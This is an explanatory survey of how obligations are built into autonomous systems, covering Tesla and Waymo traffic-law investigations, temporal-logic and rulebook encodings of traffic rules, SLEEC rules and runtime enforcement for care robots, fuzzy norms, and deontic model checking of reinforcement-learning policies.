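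Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news article, takes the fact that some cars stopped at red lights and then set off as a sign that their decision-making was at fault, not their cameras. That seems premature, because a car could stop for a red light and then mistake it for green. Some complaints to NHTSA also allege that FSD failed to detect the signal correctly.

Tesla obtained an extension to 23 February 2026 for part of its answer. NHTSA (2026) recorded that keyword searches for traffic violations had returned many unrelated items, and that 8,313 records still needed manual review. According to Sina, in early September 2026 the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and had not led to a recall. A separate investigation into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust had moved to the next stage in March.

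A newer complaint is that Teslas operating as robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA began reviewing a petition about this on 9 October 2026. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

NHTSA has published no finding that training on human driving caused any of these violations. Its main investigation also covers every version of FSD, including those released before Tesla moved to an end-to-end network.

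### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off, other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), into about 2,000 driverless Waymo cars. The investigation followed a media report from Atlanta of a car that stopped beside a bus and then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached at an angle from which the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a statement in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

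Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes a run of violations that autumn to a different cause, a software release dated 20 August that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have features that keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

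So the cars broke one obligation while carrying out another. The feature for getting out of the way had not caused this behaviour until engineers changed a different part of the software, which exposed the conflict. The hospital robot's penalty for entering the patients' room failed in a similar way when somebody changed the penalty for each step.

Waymo has said that it uses learned models to predict the behaviour of other road users and to propose the car's path, and that a separate layer checks the proposals. But the recall report does not specify whether the prediction method that changed in August was learned, so nobody outside the company can attribute the fault to learning.

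Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they would no longer prioritise moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The Austin school district listed more incidents. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, NHTSA official Topka (2025) referred to 19 documented incidents in the city and asked whether the company would suspend service at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

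The violations continued. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the district had counted 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had counted nine.

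The best-documented case happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs it from video. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up children. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out. A fifth vehicle followed it.

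The trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* blamed human error in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB has not determined a cause. The wrong answer clearly mattered, but so did a design that let the car proceed on the basis of one wrong answer. The five other vehicles also illustrate a risk of learning from traffic, because a network trained on that street that morning would have had plenty of examples of passing a school bus.

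The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether a recall had fixed the fault. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based partly on the agency's filing, notes that the total is not public. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The query was still open in mid-November, and NHTSA had not found the remedy inadequate.

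Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's schools have reported thousands of illegal passes in a school year, and officials attribute the vast majority to people, according to School Bus Fleet. But human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so the raw totals can't show which is worse. Comparing the two would also matter more for safety than for obligation, because a car that passes a stopped bus has broken the law whether or not the average driver does so more often.

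### Why "due care" resists measurement

The school-bus rule is unusually definite. Traffic law also requires drivers to take due care, which is harder to measure, as a collision on 23 January 2026 shows. A Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the company's statement in Blad, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

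Those figures measure care only from the moment the child came into view. NHTSA is also investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off times. Other children and a crossing guard were in the area, and a careful driver might have slowed down before anyone ran out. By a rough calculation, a car approaching at a little under 16 mph would have stopped in the same distance with the same braking. So the car could have reacted faster than any person and still have taken too little care, if care is also judged by how it drove before the child appeared.

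Courts can cope with this because they judge one event after it happens, with all its details. But an engineer has to decide in advance what counts as a sign of danger and how much the car should slow down for it, in situations nobody has seen yet.

### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

More definite rules translate better. Researchers often use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and combine it with measurements of speed and distance. For illustration, let d be the distance to the stop line in metres and v the speed in metres per second. A stop-sign rule could then read:

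*At some moment while d is between 0 and 3, v is at most 0.1.*

The statute only requires drivers to stop. The 3 metres and the 0.1 are choices, added because sensors are noisy and because stopping 30 metres early does not serve the law's purpose.

Such a formula can also give a margin, which shows how far a car was from complying. Here the margin is 0.1 m/s minus the car's lowest speed in the last 3 metres, so a car that stops scores +0.1 and one that rolls through at Tesla's old limit of 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) scores −2.4. A training program can use the margin to push a policy towards compliance, which would be hard with only a yes or no.

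The school-bus rule needs "until": once the car has stopped for a signalling bus, its speed must stay at zero until the bus stops signalling. This formula would not have helped in Austin on 12 January, because it depends on whether the bus is signalling, and the assistant got that wrong. Even a formula that copies the statute perfectly can let the car move when it should not if one of its inputs is false.

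### Ranking the rules

Waymo's recall concerned two reasonable duties that conflicted beside a school bus. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi and colleagues (2019) proposed a general way to settle such conflicts, which they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy.

In the rulebook scheme, a rule is a function that gives each trajectory a number, which is zero if the trajectory complies and higher for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x does better. When the rules form a single ranked list, the better trajectory is the one that does better on the highest-priority rule where the two differ.

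In an invented case, a cyclist swerves around a pothole into the path of a car, too close for the car to stop behind her. The centre line is solid and the oncoming lane is empty. The rulebook has three rules, in this order: do not collide, leave cyclists 1.5 metres, do not cross a solid line. None of the four trajectories below causes a collision.

| Trajectory | Gap to cyclist | Shortfall from 1.5 m | Distance over the line |
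|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay in lane | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 0 |
| Brake and cross by 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Brake and cross by 1 m | 1.5 m | 0 | 1.0 m |
| Brake and cross by 2 m | 2.5 m | 0 | 2.0 m |

The rule about the gap eliminates the first two trajectories. The last two tie on it, so the line rule decides between them, and the car crosses the line by 1 metre. If crossing the line at all meant hitting an oncoming lorry, the collision rule would keep the car in its lane, half a metre from the cyclist.

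A weighted sum could give the same answer, but, as with the hospital robot's penalty, a later change to another term could reverse it. If an engineer added a comfort penalty for swerving, the car might stay in its lane and pass very close to the cyclist. A comfort rule at the bottom of a rulebook could not have that effect.

Strict priority also has awkward results. One more centimetre of clearance outweighs any amount of driving on the wrong side of the line, unless the gap rule includes a tolerance. And if the cyclist is merely slow, staying behind her breaks none of the three rules. A rule about making progress would leave the car following her for miles if it ranked below the line rule, and would send the car across solid lines to pass anything slow if it ranked above. Britain's Highway Code makes an exception that lets drivers cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10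 mph or less, if the road is clear. A rulebook can include that exception in the line rule, but only if its writers think of it.

Censi and colleagues do not require a complete ranking of the rules. If nobody has decided whether passenger comfort matters more than delay to the traffic behind, two trajectories may be incomparable, and the rulebook allows either. They also showed that ranking two previously unordered rules, or adding a new rule below all the others, never reverses a preference the rulebook had already settled. A regulator could therefore set the highest-priority rules and leave the rest to manufacturers.

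A rulebook can choose among trajectories regardless of how the car produces them, so a learned network can propose several for it to choose from. But if the network learned from drivers who all roll through stop signs, it may not propose any trajectory that includes a full stop.

### Scoring learned planners

Researchers also include traffic rules in the tests they use to compare learned planners, the networks that choose a car's path. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, run planners on recorded street scenes and on computer-generated views from nearby positions, to see how they recover from small errors. To score a planner, they multiply together four results: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights. They then multiply the product by a weighted average of measures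 such as progress, comfort and lane keeping.

A planner that runs a red light scores zero for that scene, however smoothly it drives. Like a rulebook, this scoring prevents progress from making up for breaking the rule. But a planner that also hits someone gets the same zero, whereas a rulebook would rank it below one that only runs the light. The method's scores matched results from full simulation fairly well, with an R² of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier method that didn't use full simulation.

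The score disregards a planner's failure on a check if the person who drove the recorded scene also failed it. This is sensible when, for example, the person crossed into the oncoming lane to get around a parked van, because a planner should not lose marks for doing the same. But the exemption covers careless violations as well as justified ones, so a planner that follows a human driver through a red light also loses no marks. The score has no check for stop signs, so a planner loses no marks for a rolling stop even if the human driver stopped fully.

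## Care robots: rules drawn up by people and checked for conflicts

Most of the rules for a self-driving car can come from traffic law, but no similar code exists for a robot that helps someone get dressed, so people have to write its rules. Researchers at the University of York and several other institutions have developed a method for doing this. A group that includes carers, lawyers and engineers agrees on a set of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules, and software then checks the set for conflicts.

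De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) explain in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* that SLEEC rules state obligations that determine how a system responds to particular circumstances, but do not set its overall objectives. For example, a dressing robot's job is still to get its user dressed, and the rules cover matters such as whether it may open the curtains in the meantime.

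### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method for a robot, then under development, that helps someone dress at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition and a touch screen, and can control the lights and curtains. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

Townsend and colleagues start by listing principles. They take seven from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and add others, such as privacy and autonomy, from law, professional codes and AI guidelines. They do not rank the principles, because they think the importance of each depends on the setting.

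A robot cannot observe the principle of autonomy, so the group looks for an observable proxy, such as a user's assent. The group then matches each proxy to what the robot can do. Voice recognition lets it hear a user agree or refuse, and control of the curtains lets it protect her from being seen. A rule cannot depend on anything the robot is unable to detect or do, although the engineers may decide to add a missing capability.

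This matching produces simple rules, such as opening the curtains when asked. The group looks for ways each rule could damage another principle, adds exceptions (which Townsend and colleagues call defeaters), and examines the new version in the same way. It stops when further changes no longer seem to improve the rule. Townsend and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the exceptions.

They want users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, developers, ethicists, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public to take part. They do not promise agreement and accept that people may have to live with some moral conflicts. The groups that have written rules seem to be much smaller. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) lists two technical and two non-technical people for the 39 rules of a home robot called ALMI. De Sanctis and colleagues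 wrote nine rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre and revised them after interviewing four experts, all academics who had published on SLEEC methods. Patients and nurses might have raised different objections.

### The curtain rule

In Townsend and colleagues' main example, the robot respects the user's autonomy by opening the curtains when asked. But people outside could see in, so the group adds an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. This refusal may badly upset the user, which is also a harm, so the group adds a second exception that overrides the first and has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

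Townsend and colleagues record how each exception affects the principles. Keeping the curtains closed favours privacy over autonomy and psychological health, and opening them for a distressed user does the reverse.

Not everyone would accept this compromise. An adult who asks for open curtains while undressed may know that people can see in, yet the robot overrules her until she becomes highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the group and mention a further exception for night-time, when the lights are off and nobody could see in. Whatever the group decides, critics can point to the clause they dislike and propose another, which they could not do with the weights in a reward.

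### What "unless" means

A robot needs the rule in a form that a computer can reason with, and the word "unless" is easy to mistranslate. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, warn against reading it as "if and only if not". On that reading, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" makes two claims:

- If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains.
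- If the user is undressed, the robot does not open the curtains.

The sentence only suggests the claim about the undressed user. Troquard and colleagues show this with a test from the philosopher Paul Grice, based on the fact that a speaker can cancel a suggestion without contradicting herself. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome. But the speaker can add that Ana may join remotely from there, so the suggestion is not part of the sentence's meaning.

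The mistake is harmless until the rule includes an exception for distress. If the user is both undressed and highly distressed, the careless reading means that the robot does not open the curtains, while the exception means that it does. The formula then contradicts itself and cannot guide the robot.

Troquard and colleagues translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", and nothing more. "A unless B, in which case C" becomes "if not B, then A; and if B, then C". They apply this one exception at a time, with each exception inside the previous one. Let a mean that the user asks for open curtains, d that she is dressed and h that she is highly distressed. Let o be the obligation to open the curtains, n the obligation not to open them, and s the obligation to explain. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes

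(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

| User who asks for open curtains | Careless reading | Corrected form |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Open | Open |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Keep closed | Keep closed and explain |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Contradiction | Open |

Standard logic software can then work out the robot's obligations from what it has sensed. Troquard and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules, though that is unlikely to matter for sets of a few dozen rules.

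The software treats o and n only as letters. If one rule produced an obligation to open the curtains and another an obligation not to, the software would accept both unless an engineer had added a statement that o and n exclude each other. De Sanctis and colleagues add such a statement for opening and closing a door.

The order of the exceptions also matters, and people can easily overlook its effects. One of De Sanctis and colleagues' rules applies when a patient in the rehabilitation centre is not exercising during a training session:

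1. The robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest.
2. Unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages him.
3. Unless it has already encouraged him, in which case it asks how he wants to go on.
4. Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Because each exception sits inside the previous one, the robot alerts the nurse only if the patient has also done too few repetitions and already received encouragement. If a patient strains his back but completes every repetition, the robot gives him the next exercise. Someone who heard the rule read aloud would probably expect the nurse to come whether or not he had finished his repetitions. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they say that the robot's ordinary mission software should handle severe problems.

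### Conflicts in the rules for ALMI

The checking software needs rules in a fixed format. In the SLEEC language, a rule consists of a triggering event, a response, usually a deadline, and any exceptions. Conditions refer to measures, which are facts the robot can look up, such as whether the user is busy. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give this rule for ALMI:

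```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

ALMI is a prototype that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It assists its user in cooking a pasta dish, and it calls for help if there is a fire or the user is lying on the floor. Its developers chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Two of its rules deal with emergencies:

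- **Smoke rule.** When the smoke detector goes off, the robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall rule.** When someone is on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

Both look sensible, but they conflict. Calinescu and colleagues find the conflict with FDR, a model checker that explores the timed sequences of events the rules allow. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke detector goes off 30 seconds later. The smoke rule requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall, while the fall rule forbids one until four minutes have passed. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as 4 minutes in the rule and 3 in their discussion, but the rules conflict either way.)

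They suggest cutting the ban to 1 minute. This works because the robot has two minutes to call after any alarm that follows the fall, and the ban ends before that time is up. But the user's refusal then prevents the call for only a minute. Adding an exception for smoke to the fall rule would remove the conflict and keep the full four-minute ban. The robot's control software, as Calinescu and colleagues describe it, does something close to this by giving a smoke alarm priority over the ban.

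Another checker, LEGOS, analyses the whole set of rules at once and also takes a list of things the robot must still be able to do. It shows that the fall rule is too restrictive because an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot may not call for help when that person needs it most. The corrected rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. To tell whether someone is responsive, Calinescu and colleagues suggest that ALMI could ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to check for a reply.

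Both tools also detect redundant rules, where obeying one rule guarantees that the robot obeys another. For example, a rule to call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm would add nothing to the 2-minute rule. LEGOS can show that a set of rules fails to prevent some behaviour the group has listed as a concern. Because it considers all the rules together, it can also detect when three rules are impossible to obey together although any two are compatible, which FDR's pairwise comparison would miss.

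Lawyers and carers may struggle with the output of such tools. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents an editing program for people without technical training, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes how a language model can help them resolve conflicts and redundancies.

Calinescu and colleagues also check a robot's design against its rules. In their example, the engineers designed ALMI to finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker finds a sequence in which the user falls while ALMI is fetching ingredients. ALMI takes three minutes to abandon the errand and calls for help after five, a minute too late. This check requires a formal model of the robot's software, which engineers can draw up for control logic they wrote themselves but which doesn't come with a trained network.

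### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues avoid this difficulty by putting the rules in a separate program, the enforcer, that runs alongside the robot's own software. The enforcer receives the current conditions, works out which obligations apply and sends the robot the corresponding tasks, which override whatever it had planned. The robot's own software can use machine learning or any other method. The rules stay outside the learned part of the system, where people can read and replace them. Other researchers apply written norms during training or give a language model its rules in plain language.

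The nine rules are for a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why he cannot eat yet. If his glucose is low, it instead gives him an approved snack and informs a nurse. If a patient is asleep at mealtime, the robot should gently wake him within five minutes. If it does not, it should alert a nurse, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only when the obligation to wake him has not been met.

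To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random conditions and worked out in advance which obligations should follow. The enforcer got all 750 right, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. With artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but the rule sets people have written so far are much smaller. The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, though the prototype does not yet handle time limits such as the minute's rest.

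The expected answers came from the same nine rules, so the perfect score shows only that the enforcer applies the rules faithfully, not that the rules are good. De Sanctis and colleagues also did not want the robot's perception to influence the results, so the test program supplied the conditions directly and the robot never had to recognise that a patient was in pain.

### A correct rule applied to a wrong reading

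Perception is the main difficulty for a learned system. A robot needs cameras, microphones and trained networks to tell whether ordinary words like "undressed" and "highly distressed" apply. Townsend and colleagues suggest machine-learning components that detect distress in the user's speech and facial expressions, and one of their rules requires the robot to tell the user when it does this. If those components are wrong, the robot applies a correct rule to a false description of the situation. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin acted on the same kind of error.

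An illustration with invented figures shows how often this could happen. Users ask the robot to open the curtains 1,000 times. In 900 cases the user is dressed and not highly distressed. In the other 100 the user is undressed, and 10 of those users are highly distressed. The robot makes these errors, independently of one another:

- It takes 5% of undressed users for dressed, and 2% of dressed users for undressed.
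- It misses 20% of the highly distressed users, and sees high distress in 5% of the others.

| User | Requests | What the rule requires | Expected wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | 900 | Open | 17.1 |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | 90 | Keep closed | 8.8 |
| Undressed, highly distressed | 10 | Open | 1.9 |

The robot does the right thing about 97% of the time, but it exposes nearly one in ten of the users the rule was meant to protect. Of those 90 people, it mistakes 4.5 for dressed. It correctly identifies the other 85.5 as undressed, but mistakes 5% of them, or 4.3, for highly distressed and opens the curtains for that reason.

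The exception for distress lets the robot help 7.6 of the 10 distressed users, but it also causes those 4.3 exposures, which almost double the number of people exposed by mistake. Each new exception gives the robot another condition to misread, and a group that discusses only the wording of a rule will not notice the extra mistakes. The checking tools would not reveal them either, because the enforcer would derive the right obligation from each reading it received and score 1,000 out of 1,000.

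### Degrees of dress and distress

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) try to make the two words precise enough for a robot by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They also replace "unless" with a sequence of "if", "else if" and "else", which produces the same results for the curtains as Troquard and colleagues' formula.

The user scores each kind of clothing by how much it contributes to being dressed. For example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1, a nightgown or robe 0.8, and socks or a hat 0.1. The robot counts only the highest score in each category, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. It then compares the total with a threshold set by the user, here 0.8. A top and trousers score 0.9, so she is dressed, while a top and socks score only 0.5. This lets the user help define "undressed", which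 the original rule did not.

For distress, the robot reads the user's blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and takes her age into account. It grades each reading as low, medium or high, with partial membership allowed, so a pulse can be somewhat medium and somewhat high. A table of fuzzy rules links each combination to a distress level D of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The final score is the weighted average

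D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where the weight wᵢ is the degree to which the worst-fitting reading matches rule i. In Assadi and Inverardi's example the score is 0.635. Their threshold for high distress is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed.

They justify the threshold by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6. But by their own formula, if only medium and high distress contribute, a score of 0.635 means that medium distress had the larger weight, because 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. A threshold of 0.65, halfway between the two levels, would have kept the curtains closed. Fuzzy logic replaces a vague word with a number that people can inspect and dispute, but someone still has to choose that number.

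It also does not correct mistakes in perception. If the camera system misidentifies a bath towel as a dress, the towel scores 1 and the robot opens the curtains. The robot could also misread a fast pulse, which may come from a fever or from climbing the stairs. Assadi and Inverardi work through their example on paper and do not test it on people, so they report no error rates.

Calinescu and colleagues recommend training the robot on data that explicitly separates the situations the rules distinguish, such as falls with and without the user's assent. They acknowledge that recognising a user's state and intentions accurately may take more computing power than a project has available. They suggest that detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings could help, but researchers still have to work out how to link these formally to the rules.

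A robot can also ask users what they want. When a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, De Sanctis and colleagues' robot asks permission to keep the door open. The curtain robot could tell the user that she seems to be undressed and ask whether she still wants the curtains open. Her answer would be better evidence of her wishes than her pulse, though speech recognition makes mistakes too. But following her answer would settle the conflict in favour of autonomy, which the group may not have intended.

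Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project if a robot could not acquire an ability that its rules depend on, and they count cancellation as a good outcome. For the dressing robot, someone would have to decide how often it may mistake an undressed person for a dressed one. Calinescu and colleagues do not propose a figure.

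## Trained robots: finding out which obligations a policy already follows

An engineer who trains a robot on a reward, unlike a group that writes rules for a care robot, may not know what she has asked for, because the reward can commit the robot to behaviour that nobody described. In 2022 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proposed working backwards from the reward. They argue that choosing a utility function builds in ethical and social values, usually without stating them, and that a computer can recover those values as sentences in a logic of obligation. The designer and the people who have to live near the robot can then compare those sentences with what they wanted.

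### A nurse robot's formulas

The example is a nurse robot. In the formulas below, α is the robot, "cstit" is the sees-to-it-that operator, ⊗ means "ought", ¬ means "not", ◇ means "at some time", and P≥0.1 means "with a probability of at least 0.1".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [α cstit: help] | The robot sees to it that it helps the patient |
| ⊗[α cstit: ¬speed] | The robot ought to see to it that it is not speeding |
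| ⊗[α cstit: ¬◇speed] | The robot ought to see to it that it never speeds |
| ⊗[α cstit: P≥0.1[¬◇speed]] | The robot ought to see to it that it has at least a 0.1 chance of never speeding |

The last obligation is weak, since a robot could meet it and still speed on nine shifts out of ten. Someone has to choose the threshold. Makarova and Abbas (2025) note in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that engineers often derive such thresholds from component failure rates and a wider argument about what risk is acceptable.

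Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a designer who confirms that the robot ought to help its patient eventually. She would be surprised to learn that it also has an obligation, with a probability of at least 0.4, to speed away to the next patient afterwards. This unrequested obligation follows from a reward that makes speeding away the best action.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express "if it helps, it speeds" with the if–then of ordinary logic, which is true at every moment when the robot is not helping anyone. A robot that stayed parked for its whole shift would therefore satisfy the formula without helping anyone or speeding.

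### Obligations from expected value

The logic behind these formulas is called Expected Act Utilitarianism. Like the older logic used to analyse Mobileye's rules, it represents possible futures as a tree, but it adds probabilities and ranks actions by expected value rather than by dominance.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate it with a small tree, which can be read as a choice between bets. The agent can bet on a fair coin now, or wait and then either abstain or bet on a biased coin.

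```

chance   value
       ┌─ bet now ─┬─ heads                      0.5      10
       │           └─ tails                      0.5       5
start ─┤
       │           ┌─ abstain                    1.0       7
       └─ wait ────┤
                   └─ bet later ─┬─ heads        0.7       8
                                 └─ tails        0.3       4
```

The calculation starts at the right of the tree and works back:

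- Betting now is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.
- Betting later is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8.
- Abstaining is worth 7, which beats 6.8, so waiting is worth 7, on the assumption that the agent will choose well afterwards.

Betting now is therefore the only optimal action. As in the older logic, the agent's obligations are whatever every optimal action guarantees, so it ought to bet. It has no obligation to get heads, because the coin may land tails, but it ought to see to it that heads has a probability of at least 0.5.

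Under the older logic, the agent would have no obligation to bet. Betting now might bring 5 or 10 and waiting might bring 4, 7 or 8, so neither option dominates and the agent may do either.

The definition looks only at the agent's first action, so, oddly, the agent may not yet have an obligation to do what its best plan requires later. Suppose heads on the fair coin paid 8 instead of 10. Betting now would be worth 6.5, and the best plan would be to wait and then abstain. But the agent would have no obligation to abstain until it had waited, because waiting leaves the second bet open and so does not guarantee abstaining. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later defined obligations over a whole policy.

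The agent in this tree also knows exactly where it is in the tree. Other logicians have tied obligation to an agent's beliefs. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, discuss an anaesthetist whose patient has just eaten a full meal, which makes the anaesthetic deadly. A mistake in the chart leads her to believe that his stomach is empty. Their logic has one operator for what she ought to do given the facts, which is to withhold the anaesthetic, and another for what she ought to do given her justified belief, which is to give it.

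In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) defines what an agent ought to do as the action with the highest expected value across the situations it cannot tell apart. One of his examples is a known puzzle in which ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B while flood water rises. The rescuers can block one shaft, which saves everyone or no one, or block neither, which kills one miner. If value is the number of survivors and the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one has an expected value of 5 and blocking neither has a value of 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither, even though they know that blocking the right shaft would save all ten. A logic of this kind would suit the dressing robot, which has to act on an uncertain reading of whether its user is dressed.

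### The model checker

To test whether a robot has an obligation, a program first has to find the robot's optimal actions. Reinforcement learning already has a standard way to do this. It multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a number a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The quality of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

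The sum is over the states s′ that the action might lead to. P is the probability of reaching each state, R is the reward for entering it, and the last term is the quality of the best action available there. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that if the value of a history is its discounted total reward, the actions with the highest Q are exactly the optimal actions of their logic.

Their checker takes a Markov decision process, a starting state and a formula, and works in three steps:

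1. It finds the optimal actions by value iteration, which starts from a guess at each state's value and keeps recalculating it from the values of the states that can come next, until the numbers settle.
2. For each optimal first action, it builds a copy of the model in which the robot has no other first action.
3. It passes each copy to PRISM, an existing model checker for systems that involve chance. If the formula holds in every copy, the robot has the obligation.

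The copies fix only the first action and leave all later ones open. A formula with "at least 0.6" must therefore hold whatever the robot does after its first step. This makes it hard for the checker to confirm many obligations that a designer would care about. For example, a nurse robot that takes a good first step towards a patient can still turn round, so the step does not guarantee that it will help.

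### Searching for interesting obligations

The checker can only test obligations that somebody has thought to propose. Listing every obligation is impractical, because there can be more than 100,000 even with a tight limit on the length of the formulas. Most of them would be useless. For example, the list would include an obligation for the robot to see to it that it starts where it starts, because in this logic anything that is bound to be true is also obligatory.

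Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a search that learns which obligations a given person finds interesting. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good candidates when evaluating each one takes a lot of effort, as it does here because a person has to do it. The person first rates some random obligations from 0 to 100. A statistical model compares the obligations' formulas as strings of symbols and predicts how she would rate new ones. A second program recombines and alters formulas to find one worth asking her about, and the checker rejects any that express obligations the robot does not have. She rates the new formula, the model updates its predictions, and the cycle repeats.

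A pilot study tested the search with four graduate students in computer science who already knew formal logic and Markov decision processes. The test system was "cliff-world", a grid with 14 positions the agent can occupy. The agent starts at square 10 and has to reach square 14 without falling off a cliff, which counts as square 0. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. The students imagined that they had trained the agent as a black box, and they had to judge whether its obligations matched their expectation that it would reach the goal reliably and avoid the cliff.

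Each student rated 10 random obligations and then 20 that the search proposed one at a time. The program then produced 10 final formulas, and the student rated these mixed with 10 new random ones. All the formulas described obligations that the agent had.

| | Final formulas from the search | Random formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 100 | 66 | 13 |
| Share of the top quarter of ratings | 95% | 5% |
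| Share of the second quarter | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the third quarter | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the bottom quarter | 5% | 95% |

The difference is clear, but the random formulas were easy to beat. One of them concerned the chance that the agent stays in square 13 until it reaches the cliff, but square 13 is a wall, so the agent can never be there. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that most of the random formulas were about as uninformative. A harder test would compare the search with formulas that an engineer wrote by hand in the same amount of time.

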